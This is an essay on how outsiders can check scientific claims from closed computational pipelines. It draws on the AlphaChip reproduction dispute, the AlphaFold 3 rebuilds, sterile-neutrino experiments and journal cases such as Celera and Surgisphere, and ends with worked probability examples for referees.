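*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) described a program that Google later named AlphaChip. Engineers divide a chip into blocks, and each block contains macros (large components, mostly memory) and many more standard cells (small logic gates). AlphaChip places the macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler method then places clusters of standard cells, and AlphaChip receives a score, the proxy cost, that combines estimated wire length with the crowding of components and wires. It learns to lower this cost over many attempts. It can also train on other blocks beforehand (pre-training). For the main results, it pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours and then spent up to six hours on each new block.

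According to the article's abstract, the layouts are "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The main evidence came from five blocks of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. In all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in the automated layout than in the human engineers' layout. But the total delay across all late signals was lower in the human layout for three of the five blocks, so "comparable" is generous.

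Outsiders could not rerun the comparison because Google kept the TPU blocks secret. In January 2022, seven months after publication, Google released code with one public test design, a processor called Ariane. The release did not include a pre-trained model, and two important functions came only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read.

### The San Diego rebuild

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues worked out what the two compiled functions did and wrote open versions of them. They also found that the released code differed from the article. The article weighted wire crowding and component crowding at 0.01 each in the score, while the code used 0.5 and 1.0, and Google engineers advised using 0.5 for both. The code was also designed to start from component positions produced by a commercial design tool, which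 the article had not mentioned.

The team ran Google's code on three public designs, each in two chip technologies, and compared it with simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that shifts and swaps components at random and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires in five of the six cases and a better proxy cost in four, but Google's method had less total signal delay in four. Human experts beat Google's method on the two larger designs.

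Andrew Kahng, the senior researcher on the team, had reviewed Google's article and praised it in a commentary in *Nature*. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), the journal withdrew that commentary after he changed his mind. He had also helped write RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov combined the San Diego results with an unpublished study by other Google researchers, which had also found simulated annealing better. He objected that the 2021 article did not state how many macros each block had, tested too few blocks for such noisy measurements, and left pre-training time out of its six-hour figure. He concluded that readers could have no confidence in the article's main claims.

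Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not tested their method. It had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. It had used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. It had stopped training too early on four designs, and all its designs used older chip technology. They also pointed out that Markov had co-written the unpublished study without saying so in his article, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

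Markov defended the San Diego team for testing without pre-training. He pointed out that Google's own instructions described pre-training as unnecessary for reproducing the results, and that Google had said there that it could not share the pre-trained model. The team was therefore not careless to leave it out, but a test without pre-training is still weak evidence of how well the method works with it.

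### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described this kind of deadlock in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber's critics took this as evidence against his claim, but a supporter could say the new detectors were not good enough.

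To test a gravitational-wave detector, physicists want to see whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether there are waves to detect, and they need a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that physicists ended the dispute partly by judging one another's skill and reputation.

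A small calculation shows how much the regress weakens the evidence from a failed rebuild. Suppose a checker starts out 50 percent sure of the claim. Suppose also that a faithful rebuild of a sound pipeline succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a botched one 10 percent. If the claim is false, any rebuild has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed.

| Chance that the rebuild is faithful | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
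|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 95% | 13% | 95% |

If a rebuilt pipeline reproduces the original result, that is convincing even if the builders were clumsy, because a botched rebuild would seldom give the expected answer by luck. This holds only if the builders did not keep adjusting the pipeline until it gave that answer. A failure to reproduce the result means much more when the checker has separate grounds for thinking the rebuild is faithful.

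### Calibration and reference cases

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied to Collins in 1994 that experimenters can get such grounds by calibration, which means testing an apparatus on a signal they already understand. Weber's critics had fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and successfully detected them. Their method of analysis picked up the pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses, so some critics also analysed their data by his method, and still found no waves.

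Franklin also pointed to an error unrelated to sensitivity. Weber had reported that his detector and another group's registered events at the same moments, but the two groups' clocks were set to different time zones, and the events were more than four hours apart.

Collins's best answer is that calibration assumes the test signal resembles the unknown one. This is true, and no procedure removes the assumption entirely. But people can argue about a resemblance with evidence, and they can do it before they know which answer it will favour. For a pipeline, the owner and the builders could proceed as follows:

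1. The owner names every component it considers essential, such as pre-training, and the computing power required.
2. It supplies several reference cases, with the inputs and the results its own pipeline gave. Each essential component should make a measurable difference in at least one of them. Some cases should be ones where the pipeline does badly, because a faithful rebuild should do badly there too.
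3. The owner runs each case several times, and both sides use the spread of the results to decide how close a match must be.
4. An outsider keeps some of the results secret, so that the builders cannot adjust their version to fit them.
5. Once the rebuild has passed, the builders freeze it and run the disputed test. They publish the outcome either way.

An owner that refuses to supply reference cases can still dispute a failed rebuild, but a checker should give its objections less weight.

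Cheng and colleagues had done part of this in 2023. Google engineers ran the released code on one of the team's versions of Ariane, and the two sides' training curves and final measurements were similar. Goldie and colleagues dismiss this check because it covered one simple case without pre-training. They are right, because the check showed that the San Diego team could run the code, but it did not test pre-training, the component in dispute.

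### The second test

Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024, and Cheng and colleagues repeated their work with it. A journal accepted the updated study in December 2025, four and a half years after the original article.

| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, and the team's own |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
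| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Length of training | Up to 6 hours after pre-training | 200 rounds | 400 rounds |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

This time the reference case was better. Google's website gave figures for its public 7-nanometre version of Ariane that work out to a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The San Diego team got 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it. Both results are slightly better than Google's, which makes it hard to argue that the team had weakened the method.

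Simulated annealing still did better, at 0.750. It took 11 hours on ordinary processors, while the pre-trained AlphaChip took 55 hours and also used eight graphics processors. On a version of Ariane four times as large, annealing had a slightly better proxy cost and an estimated wire length about 12 percent shorter, and it took 10 hours instead of 189.

Google's complaint about pre-training was partly justified. On BlackParrot, a larger processor design, in 7-nanometre technology, pre-training shortened AlphaChip's wires by 22 percent. On the enlarged Ariane, training failed without it. But annealing's wires on BlackParrot were still 18 percent shorter than the pre-trained AlphaChip's. AlphaChip did have the better proxy cost on a third design, MemPool, in two technologies.

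The team's later results also did not support one of its own criticisms. In 2023 it had found that starting positions from a commercial tool shortened the wires by 7 to 10 percent, which suggested that Google's method owed part of its success to other software. That benefit disappeared with the newer code and longer training. Goldie and colleagues had reported the same result from a test on a TPU block.

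Anyone who repeats such a test should run it more than once. The San Diego team found that, of two runs with the same machine, design and random seed, one could learn normally while the other failed.

### Where the chip dispute stands

The updated study is good evidence that the method Google released does not generally beat well-run older methods on public designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of nobody outside Google who had published a successful reproduction of the original claims. They could not test whether AlphaChip beat Google's engineers on five secret blocks in 2020, because nobody outside Google has the blocks, the engineers' layouts or the pre-training data. Markov adds that without the pre-training data, outsiders cannot tell whether the released model was already trained on a design they use to test it.

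Google's other evidence is internal. A second Google team reproduced the results with its own code. In May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks without knowing which method had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google cannot name the programs because their licences forbid published comparisons. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says AlphaChip has produced more of the layout in each new generation of TPU. Google would be unlikely to risk an expensive chip to protect an article, so AlphaChip is probably useful to it. But we can't tell from the chips whether simulated annealing would have done as well. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks and received none.

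*Nature* announced an investigation of the article in September 2023 and finished it in April 2024. In September 2024 it published an addendum instead of a retraction. Releasing one TPU block, disguised if necessary, along with the engineers' layout would have settled more than the investigation did.

### The open versions of AlphaFold 3

Rebuilding AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, went much more smoothly. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code until November. By then other groups had built their own versions. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. A group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, within a week of DeepMind's code, and published its training code as well.

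A standard test called PoseBusters measures how often a program places a small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position on a protein. AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 76 percent of 428 cases, and Chai-1's developers later reported 77 percent. The difference is only a few molecules and isn't meaningful, but the match is strong evidence that the published method works as described. Boltz-1's developers also reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. OpenFold3, an academic project, has taken longer. Its developers released a preview in October 2025 and said it did not yet match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule.

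Several things made this easier than rebuilding AlphaChip. DeepMind had published detailed pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program. The training data came mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Most importantly, anyone could compare a prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory, so the builders had reference cases and could judge their version without DeepMind's help.

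Rebuilding also reproduced the original's weaknesses. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues at the University of Basel tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and another rebuild on about 2,600 structures that were newer than the training data. All four did much worse when a molecule bound to its protein in a way unlike anything in their training data. Anyone who treated the four as independent evidence would have trusted them too much on those molecules, just as rival teams can mislead when they share errors.

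### Waiting for others to catch up

Sometimes a checker doesn't need to build a pipeline, because other people will soon have an equivalent one. In December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best closed models on sale. The lag behind the models that companies keep for internal use is longer, and nobody outside those companies can measure it well.

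A delay of a year or so is acceptable for a claim about an enzyme that nobody plans to use yet, but too long for a doctor choosing a treatment or a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release next month. Waiting also helps only if the model was the scarce part of the pipeline, because a better open model will not give an outsider Google's TPU blocks or a company's patient records.

Publishing a finding also makes it harder to test whether another model can reach it independently. If somebody in 2027 gives an open model the brief that led Anthropic's agents to the ART repeats, the model may well report them, but it may also have read about them in training. An owner can prepare for this by keeping some findings from the same run unpublished and giving an outsider time-stamped fingerprints of them. Anthropic's search produced 19 reports, and any that are still secret could serve as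 hidden answers. If a later model also finds several of these, it cannot have copied them.

For a later test to be possible, the owner has to keep:

- a frozen copy of the input data, since public databases change every week
- the full instructions, the tools and the software that scored the results
- the model itself, even after the company stops selling it, so that a later disagreement can be traced to the model or to something else
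- physical samples, where the pipeline made any
- all the outputs, including those that nobody followed up.

Storing these costs little compared with the original run. If only the owner controls the archive, they can easily lose or edit it, so an outside body should hold a copy, encrypted if necessary.

### Testing what else must be true

A checker can also test a claim's other consequences instead of rebuilding the pipeline. Physicists tested cold fusion this way by looking for the neutrons it should have produced. They have used the same approach far more thoroughly on the sterile neutrino.

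Neutrinos come in three known types, named after the electron, the muon and the tau. As Junk and Lyons explain, a neutrino can change type as it travels because each type is a mixture of states with different masses. In the 1990s the LSND experiment at Los Alamos sent muon antineutrinos into a tank of oil and detected about 88 more electron antineutrinos than expected. This implied that roughly 0.26 percent had changed type within 30 metres, far too short a distance for the three known types to explain the change. Some physicists proposed a fourth type, called sterile because it would not interact through the weak nuclear force as the others do.

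LSND stopped taking data in 1998. MiniBooNE, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, later looked for the same effect at higher energies and also found an excess, although its detector could not distinguish electrons from single photons. The strongest evidence against the idea came from experiments that took a quite different approach.

If muon neutrinos turn into electron neutrinos by way of a fourth state, that state must contain some of both types. Let e be its electron share and m its muon share. The largest fraction of muon neutrinos that can turn into electron neutrinos is then 4em. But neutrinos of both types must also vanish from their own beams. For small shares, the largest fraction of electron neutrinos that can disappear is about 4e, and of muon neutrinos about 4m. Therefore

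largest appearance ≈ (largest electron disappearance × largest muon disappearance) / 4

Two experiments can together limit how many muon neutrinos turn into electron neutrinos without either having to look for that change. Suppose, in round numbers, that one shows that at most 10 percent of electron neutrinos disappear, and the other that at most 4 percent of muon neutrinos do. Then at most 0.1 percent of muon neutrinos can turn into electron neutrinos, which is less than half of what LSND reported.

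In 2020 physicists combined measurements of electron antineutrinos from nuclear reactors in China and France with MINOS+ measurements of muon neutrinos 735 kilometres from their source. Too few neutrinos had disappeared to fit the explanation that LSND and MiniBooNE favoured, a fourth kind of neutrino. The combined results ruled out that explanation at 90 percent confidence unless the fourth neutrino weighed more than about 3.6 electronvolts.

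Two further results appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. KATRIN, a German experiment built to measure the mass of neutrinos, measured the energies of electrons from decaying tritium. A fourth neutrino would put a small kink in the distribution of those energies, and KATRIN found none. MicroBooNE, in the same beam as MiniBooNE, used a detector that can distinguish electrons from photons. It also took data from a second beam, because electron neutrinos that appear in a single beam can offset the loss of those present from the start. MicroBooNE ruled out a single light sterile neutrino as the explanation of both the LSND and MiniBooNE results at 95 percent confidence.

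These experiments tested the proposed explanation for LSND's extra events but did not check the original observation. Nobody knows what produced those events, and a theory with several new particles could still be consistent with the limits the experiments set. Testing a claim by its consequences can only refute the claim in combination with the assumptions used to derive those consequences. Here, the assumptions were that there is one extra neutrino and that it does nothing else unusual.

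A consequence of a claim is a good test of it if rival explanations do not predict the same consequence and the experiment is sensitive enough to detect it. For example, if a company is right that its pipeline has found the protein a drug acts on, the drug should stop working in cells that lack the protein. Any laboratory that can edit genes could test this without knowing how the pipeline works, but it would first have to show that the drug works in the unedited cells.

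### What each route is worth

Researchers usually look for a claim's consequences first because doing so often takes few resources, and the data may already exist. KATRIN and MINOS+ had other purposes, and their limits on sterile neutrinos were almost a by-product. But claims about the pipeline itself, such as how fast it works, have few consequences that outsiders can measure.

A rebuild costs far more, and its value depends on how the answer will be used. Suppose a company is 70 percent sure of a finding. Acting on it will earn $5 million if the finding is true and lose $10 million if it is false, so acting at once is worth $0.5 million on average. Suppose the company instead acts only if a rebuild succeeds, and the rebuild is as likely to be botched as faithful. With the success rates used earlier, this is worth $1.6 million on average, before subtracting the cost of the rebuild. If reference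 cases make the rebuild 95 percent likely to be faithful, this rises to about $2.9 million. The company should therefore pay up to $1.1 million for the first kind of rebuild and $2.4 million for the second.

Few single findings justify rebuilding a pipeline. The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could justify it easily because they wanted a program they could use every day, and their work also checked DeepMind's claim without extra effort. A checker who wants a pipeline rebuilt should therefore look for people who want one for their own use. If there are none and the decision can wait, it is better to put the data, samples and model in an outside archive now, since a laboratory that attempts the rebuild years later cannot recover a deleted model.

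## Refereeing and publishing a claim that cannot be rerun

An owner that wants to publish a finding in a journal needs the approval of editors and referees it does not employ. Before accepting the paper, they can ask for confidential files, have outsiders test the pipeline, require the owner to deposit data or a model with a third party, or tell the authors to claim less. If the owner refuses, they can reject the paper. They lose most of this power once the paper is published. The National Research Council's *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003), a US report on what authors owe their readers, cites a survey of geneticists. Of those who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind published work, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years.

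The report also offers a rule for deciding how much to ask for. Authors should supply whatever a skilled colleague needs to verify the paper's main claims and build on them, so what they must release depends on what they claim. The National Research Council illustrates this with imaginary papers on the kangaroo. Authors who announce the complete genome must release all of it. Authors who announce 57 new enzymes of a certain type need to release only those 57 sequences, even if they read the whole genome to find them. But if they call their list of enzymes complete, they must release the whole genome, because nobody can confirm completeness without it. A referee can therefore ask an owner who wants to withhold data either to release what the claim requires or to narrow the claim.

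### Celera's human genome

In February 2001 *Science* published a draft of the human genome by Celera Genomics, a company that sold access to its sequence data. *Science* normally required authors to put DNA sequences in GenBank or a similar public database, but it let Celera keep the genome on the company's own website. Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* reports that academics could take only a million DNA letters at a time without further permission. They could not redistribute the data, and companies had to accept different terms. *Science* required Celera to give it a copy of the database, which the journal could release if the company tightened the terms.

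The National Research Council called this "static" access, meaning readers could verify the paper's results but could not freely combine the sequence with other data. It judged the arrangement inconsistent with the principles of publication. But static access was the more important kind for checking the results. Anyone could also compare the sequence with the draft that a publicly funded consortium had published in *Nature* the same month.

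Celera's claim about its method was harder to check. The company said it could assemble a genome from random fragments without first mapping where they belonged, but it had also used the consortium's public data. Leaders of the consortium argued in 2002 that Celera's paper was therefore no real test of the method. Celera disagreed, and no one could settle the question from the finished sequence alone.

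Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, told Russo that the Celera arrangement was "an aberration" but would not rule out another. In April 2002 the journal published the agricultural company Syngenta's rice genome on similar terms, after twenty scientists had written to its advisers to protest the prospect of more such exceptions. Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002) reports that Kennedy admitted he had no system for enforcing the terms.

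A better arrangement followed a month later, when Celera published a comparison of the human genome with one mouse chromosome. It put that chromosome in GenBank, which gave readers everything the paper's claims depended on, and continued to sell the rest of the mouse genome. Celera stopped selling subscriptions in 2005 and put 30 billion letters of human, rat and mouse DNA in GenBank, Agres reports in *Dueling Databases*.

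### Google's breast-cancer screening study

On 1 January 2020 *Nature* published a study by Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, of an AI system that reads mammograms. On American test data, the system's rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of false alarms was 5.7 points lower. On British data, the reductions were 2.7 and 1.2 points. Google did not release the code or the trained model.

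Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto and his colleagues objected in *Nature* that October. They pointed out that the article omitted settings needed to rebuild the system, such as how fast the models learned and how the team had altered images during training. Without those details and the code, they argued, the study had much less scientific value.

McKinney and colleagues replied that much of their code depended on Google's internal systems and would be of little use elsewhere. They had no right to share the American hospital's scans, although researchers could apply for the British ones. They also thought releasing the model could endanger patients if someone used it without regulatory approval, and might reveal information about the people in its training data. They added that developers needed to earn a return on medical technology. However, they published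 more of the missing settings in an addendum.

The addendum answered the narrowest part of the objection. Even complete code would not have shown whether the system worked at a new hospital. The reasons for withholding the model were respectable, but they applied to giving it to everybody, and checking the study required only one outside group to run the model on scans that Google had never seen.

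*Nature* could have asked for an outside test without asking Google to publish its model or the hospitals to publish their scans, as the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge shows. In that challenge, whose results appeared in March 2020, teams sent their programs to the organisers, who ran them on private scans from the United States and Sweden that never left the organisers' computers. None of the programs beat the radiologists on its own, although combining the best ones with a radiologist's judgement reduced false alarms. These results are only weak evidence against Google's system, which was a different program tested in a different comparison.

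### Surgisphere

Surgisphere, a small American company, said it collected patient records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. In May 2020 two leading medical journals published studies of Covid-19 based on its data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article covered 8,910 patients and found no sign that common blood-pressure drugs made the disease more deadly. The *Lancet* article covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Within days the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

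Readers soon noticed that the numbers looked wrong. *The Guardian* found that the *Lancet* article reported 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere said that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong continent. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking, among other things, which hospitals had supplied the data.

The authors from outside the company had put their names to the results without seeing the raw data. They then commissioned an audit, but Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full data set, saying that this would breach its agreements with hospitals. On 4 June both journals retracted the articles, the *Lancet* 13 days after publication.

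The next day, the investigators running a large randomised trial announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital. This result agreed with part of the *Lancet* article, but it is no evidence that Surgisphere's data were real, because many doctors already doubted the drug.

Nobody outside Surgisphere had examined any of the original records, and neither journal had required it. In September 2020 the *Lancet* journals changed their rules to require that more than one author access and verify the data. In a partnership between academics and a company, one of those authors must be an academic. For papers on large collections of patient records, the editors also look for a referee who knows that kind of data. These rules would have stopped the Surgisphere article or forced someone to sign a false statement. They offer less protection when the data's owner gives its academic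 partner a prepared spreadsheet that the partner cannot trace back to a hospital.

### AlphaFold 3

*Nature* published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 without its code. One of the referees, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He and nine colleagues protested in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao et al.).

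DeepMind offered a free website where anyone could make predictions, but it limited users to ten a day and, more importantly, accepted only certain small molecules. One of the paper's central claims, and the one that mattered most to drug researchers, was that AlphaFold 3 could predict how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. Outsiders could test the program on many other things, but they could not test this claim because the site did not let them enter new drug-like molecules.

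Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, defended the decision to publish AlphaFold 3 without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The journal's policy favours sharing code but allows exceptions, and she mentioned biosecurity and ethics among the factors that editors consider. When it makes an exception, *Nature* asks for an alternative, which in this case was pseudocode. Wankowicz and colleagues replied that turning pseudocode into a working program would take months. Both sides had a point, because other groups did rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the published description, but the first versions took about four months and the referees had needed something to run before publication.

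After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Signatures passed 1,000 by the end of May, according to GEN Biotechnology's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. The code appeared on 11 November. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, notes that users still had to apply for the trained parameters and wait two or three days for approval. *Nature* recorded the code's release in an addendum later that month.

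The protest worked, but only after publication, and because hundreds of structural biologists cared about this program. A less famous pipeline will not attract a petition. *Nature* could have made the same request privately in the spring, while DeepMind was still waiting for the journal's decision. At the least, it could have had someone run Dunbrack's choice of molecules through the full program.

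### Whether journals should publish closed work

Kennedy defended the Celera paper by arguing that publishing with restrictions was better than not publishing. If journals insist on full release, a company may issue a press release instead, and then no referee sees the work. Syngenta's spokesman told Genome Biology that the company published partly to have referees scrutinise the work. Ron Cantrell, who directed the International Rice Research Institute, welcomed the rice paper because it gave researchers who work for poor farmers data they would not otherwise have had.

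Michael Ashburner, a Cambridge geneticist who signed the protest, thought that companies wanted the prestige of a scientific paper without accepting the obligations. He said Syngenta should take out a paid advertisement. Wankowicz and colleagues objected in much the same way 22 years later, writing that DeepMind's disclosures were "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* suggests posting such work as a preprint, an article that no referee has approved, until the authors release everything.

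Preprints weaken Kennedy's argument, because a company that cannot meet a journal's conditions can still describe its work in full. The National Research Council also doubted that exceptions lead to the publication of much research that would otherwise stay secret, since companies benefit from publishing and will often accept ordinary terms. Celera's mouse paper and DeepMind's quick promise are consistent with this, though an owner with a more valuable secret might decline to publish.

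Surgisphere is the clearest example of the harm a journal can do by lending its name to a claim. A table of deaths on the company's website would probably not have interrupted an international trial. Publication in the *Lancet* gave the table authority, and readers assumed that somebody had checked more than the text.

A journal should publish work that outsiders cannot rerun only if its referees, or people they trust, have had access that ordinary readers lack, and only if the article explains how they used it. Otherwise peer review adds little to the company's own announcement. Claims with a certificate, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, don't need this requirement because readers can check them without anyone's permission.

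### Journal policies and proposals in 2026

Most journals' rules on access concern data and code, and few of them deal with closed AI models.

| Venue | Rule | What an owner may still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | Authors share data and code on reasonable request, but editors can accept a substitute such as pseudocode | The working program |
| PLOS journals | No articles based solely on proprietary data that the authors will not release | Data that would identify patients |
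| *The Lancet* | More than one author must have verified the data, including an academic if a company is a partner | The data, from everyone else |
| *American Journal of Political Science* | A university reruns the analysis before publication | How the authors collected the data |
| ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology | Referees should not demand comparisons with closed models | Details of any closed model that the authors chose to study |

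The National Academies committee heard that reproducing an article under the political science journal's rule takes about eight hours, less than an editor might fear. But the rule depends on authors supplying working code and data, which an owner may refuse to do.

When they wrote *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues knew of no policy on studying closed models at any research venue apart from the ACL guidance. They propose choosing a model to suit the claim. A closed model is good enough to show that something is possible, or to produce a solution that others can verify, such as a proof. It is usually not good enough for measuring how well a model performs, comparing it with others or explaining its behaviour.

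Claims about commercial language models can be hard to rerun partly because companies change a model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's scores at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions. A commercial product may also combine the model with hidden instructions, filters or a web search, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced the answer. Many products return only text, without the probabilities that the model assigned to other answers. The researchers advise referees to treat a failure to deal with these problems as valid grounds for rejection, and editors to consider requiring authors to complete a checklist.

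That advice is mainly for researchers who use somebody else's model and could switch to an open one. An owner writing about its own pipeline cannot switch, but it can solve the version problem much more easily than a customer can, by keeping a copy of the version it ran. A referee should insist that the owner keep this copy and list the other parts of the system.

Psychologists have made similar proposals. In a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) want researchers to prioritise open models and standardise how they report model use. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* provides such a standard, which a group of specialists agreed on. Checklists make omissions easier to notice and take little effort to fill in. But the owner supplies the answers,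 so a completed checklist is still the owner's testimony.

Mathematicians have focused on credit and purpose, since proof checkers can often settle whether a result is correct. Hammersley describes the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026 and signed by thousands of mathematicians, as a set of recommendations for using AI responsibly in research and publication. The declaration reserves credit for humans, whereas Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP lists Claude as its only author. Referees need to know who will answer queries and correct mistakes, so editors should require a named person to take responsibility for both, regardless of who is listed as the author.

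In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding. A referee can therefore accept a machine-checked proof as correct and still send the paper back because nobody can learn anything from it.

### A referee's decision in numbers

Suppose a company submits a paper claiming that its pipeline has found a compound that slows a bacterium's growth. The referee thinks one such claim in ten is true. The reported result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, because the company may have picked it from 20 attempts. The referee asks for two checks. The pipeline passes a hidden-answer test, which has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a random sample of the raw records is clean, which has a ratio of 3 taken alone.

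| Evidence so far | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 10% |
| Reported result | 0.11 × 1.6 = 0.18 | 15% |
| Hidden-answer test passed | 0.18 × 5 = 0.89 | 47% |
| Clean records, if the two checks are independent | 0.89 × 3 = 2.67 | 73% |
| Clean records, if they add nothing to the test | 0.89 × 1 = 0.89 | 47% |

The difference could determine whether the paper is published. An editor who thinks publishing a false claim does twice as much harm as publishing a true one does good should accept the paper only if the probability that its claim is true is above 67 percent.

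A clean sample could add nothing once a claim has passed the hidden-answer test. Suppose there are 100 false claims of this kind. Eighty come from careless pipelines and all fail the test, but 12 of these claims have clean records. The other 20 come from sound pipelines whose owners picked out a fluke. Of these, 18 pass the test and 18 have clean records, and passing doesn't change the chance of clean records. Of true claims, 90 percent pass the test and 90 percent have clean records.

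Once the referee knows that a claim passed the test, clean records add no evidence for it. Among true claims, 90 percent pass the test and 90 percent have clean records. Among false claims, 18 percent pass and 30 percent have clean records, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.18 = 5 for a pass alone and 0.90/0.30 = 3 for clean records alone. But every false claim that passes comes from a sound pipeline, and false claims from sound pipelines have clean records as often as true claims do, so after a pass the records have a likelihood ratio of 1.

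The referee should instead ask what could still be wrong after the first check. Here, the result could still be a fluke, so the best second check is to test the compound again on fresh samples, with the analysis fixed in advance. With the error rates used earlier for this kind of test, a success is 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises the claim's probability from 47 to 93 percent. A failure lowers it to 16 percent.

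All these inputs are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. A referee who started at 5 percent instead of 10 would reach only 56 percent with two independent checks. Writing the numbers down is still useful, because two referees who disagree can then see whether they disagree about the claim or about the value of a check.

### What to ask for first

The best order depends on the claim, but for most findings a referee can start with requests that take the owner an hour and leave the expensive ones until last:

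1. A list of the separate claims, with the proof, sequence, program or other object that would let readers check each one.
2. The number of attempts, the rule for choosing which to report, and the name of the person who vouches for both.
3. The names of those who have examined the raw data, including at least one person the owner does not employ.
4. A few totals that the referee can compare with public figures, as *The Guardian* did with Australian deaths.
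5. The original records for a random sample of cases, which the referee picks.
6. A hidden-answer test on cases like those in the paper.
7. A repeat on fresh data, with the analysis fixed beforehand and an outsider collecting or holding the data.

The editor should also have the owner deposit the model, code and data with an outside body, under written conditions for opening them, much as *Science* held a copy of Celera's database.

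If the owner refuses a request, the referee doesn't always have to reject the paper, because the authors can remove the claim that the request was meant to check. A company that won't show its failed runs can still report that a compound works if an outside laboratory has confirmed it, but should not report a success rate.

### Telling readers what outsiders checked

"Peer-reviewed" tells readers very little about a closed pipeline, and "independently verified" can mislead them if it covers only one part of the claim. A short statement in the article can be much more exact. For the compound, it might read:

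> A university laboratory tested the compound on fresh samples, using an analysis that the company had fixed in advance, and confirmed that it slows growth. One referee chose 60 of the original records, compared them with the published data and found no discrepancies. The company says that it made 20 attempts and that nobody guided the pipeline after the first instruction. Nobody outside the company has checked either statement or run the pipeline.

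The published paper should name the laboratory and whoever paid for its work. It should also list any check the owner refused, since readers may otherwise assume nobody asked for it. The abstract should summarize these disclosures in one sentence, because many people will read nothing else.
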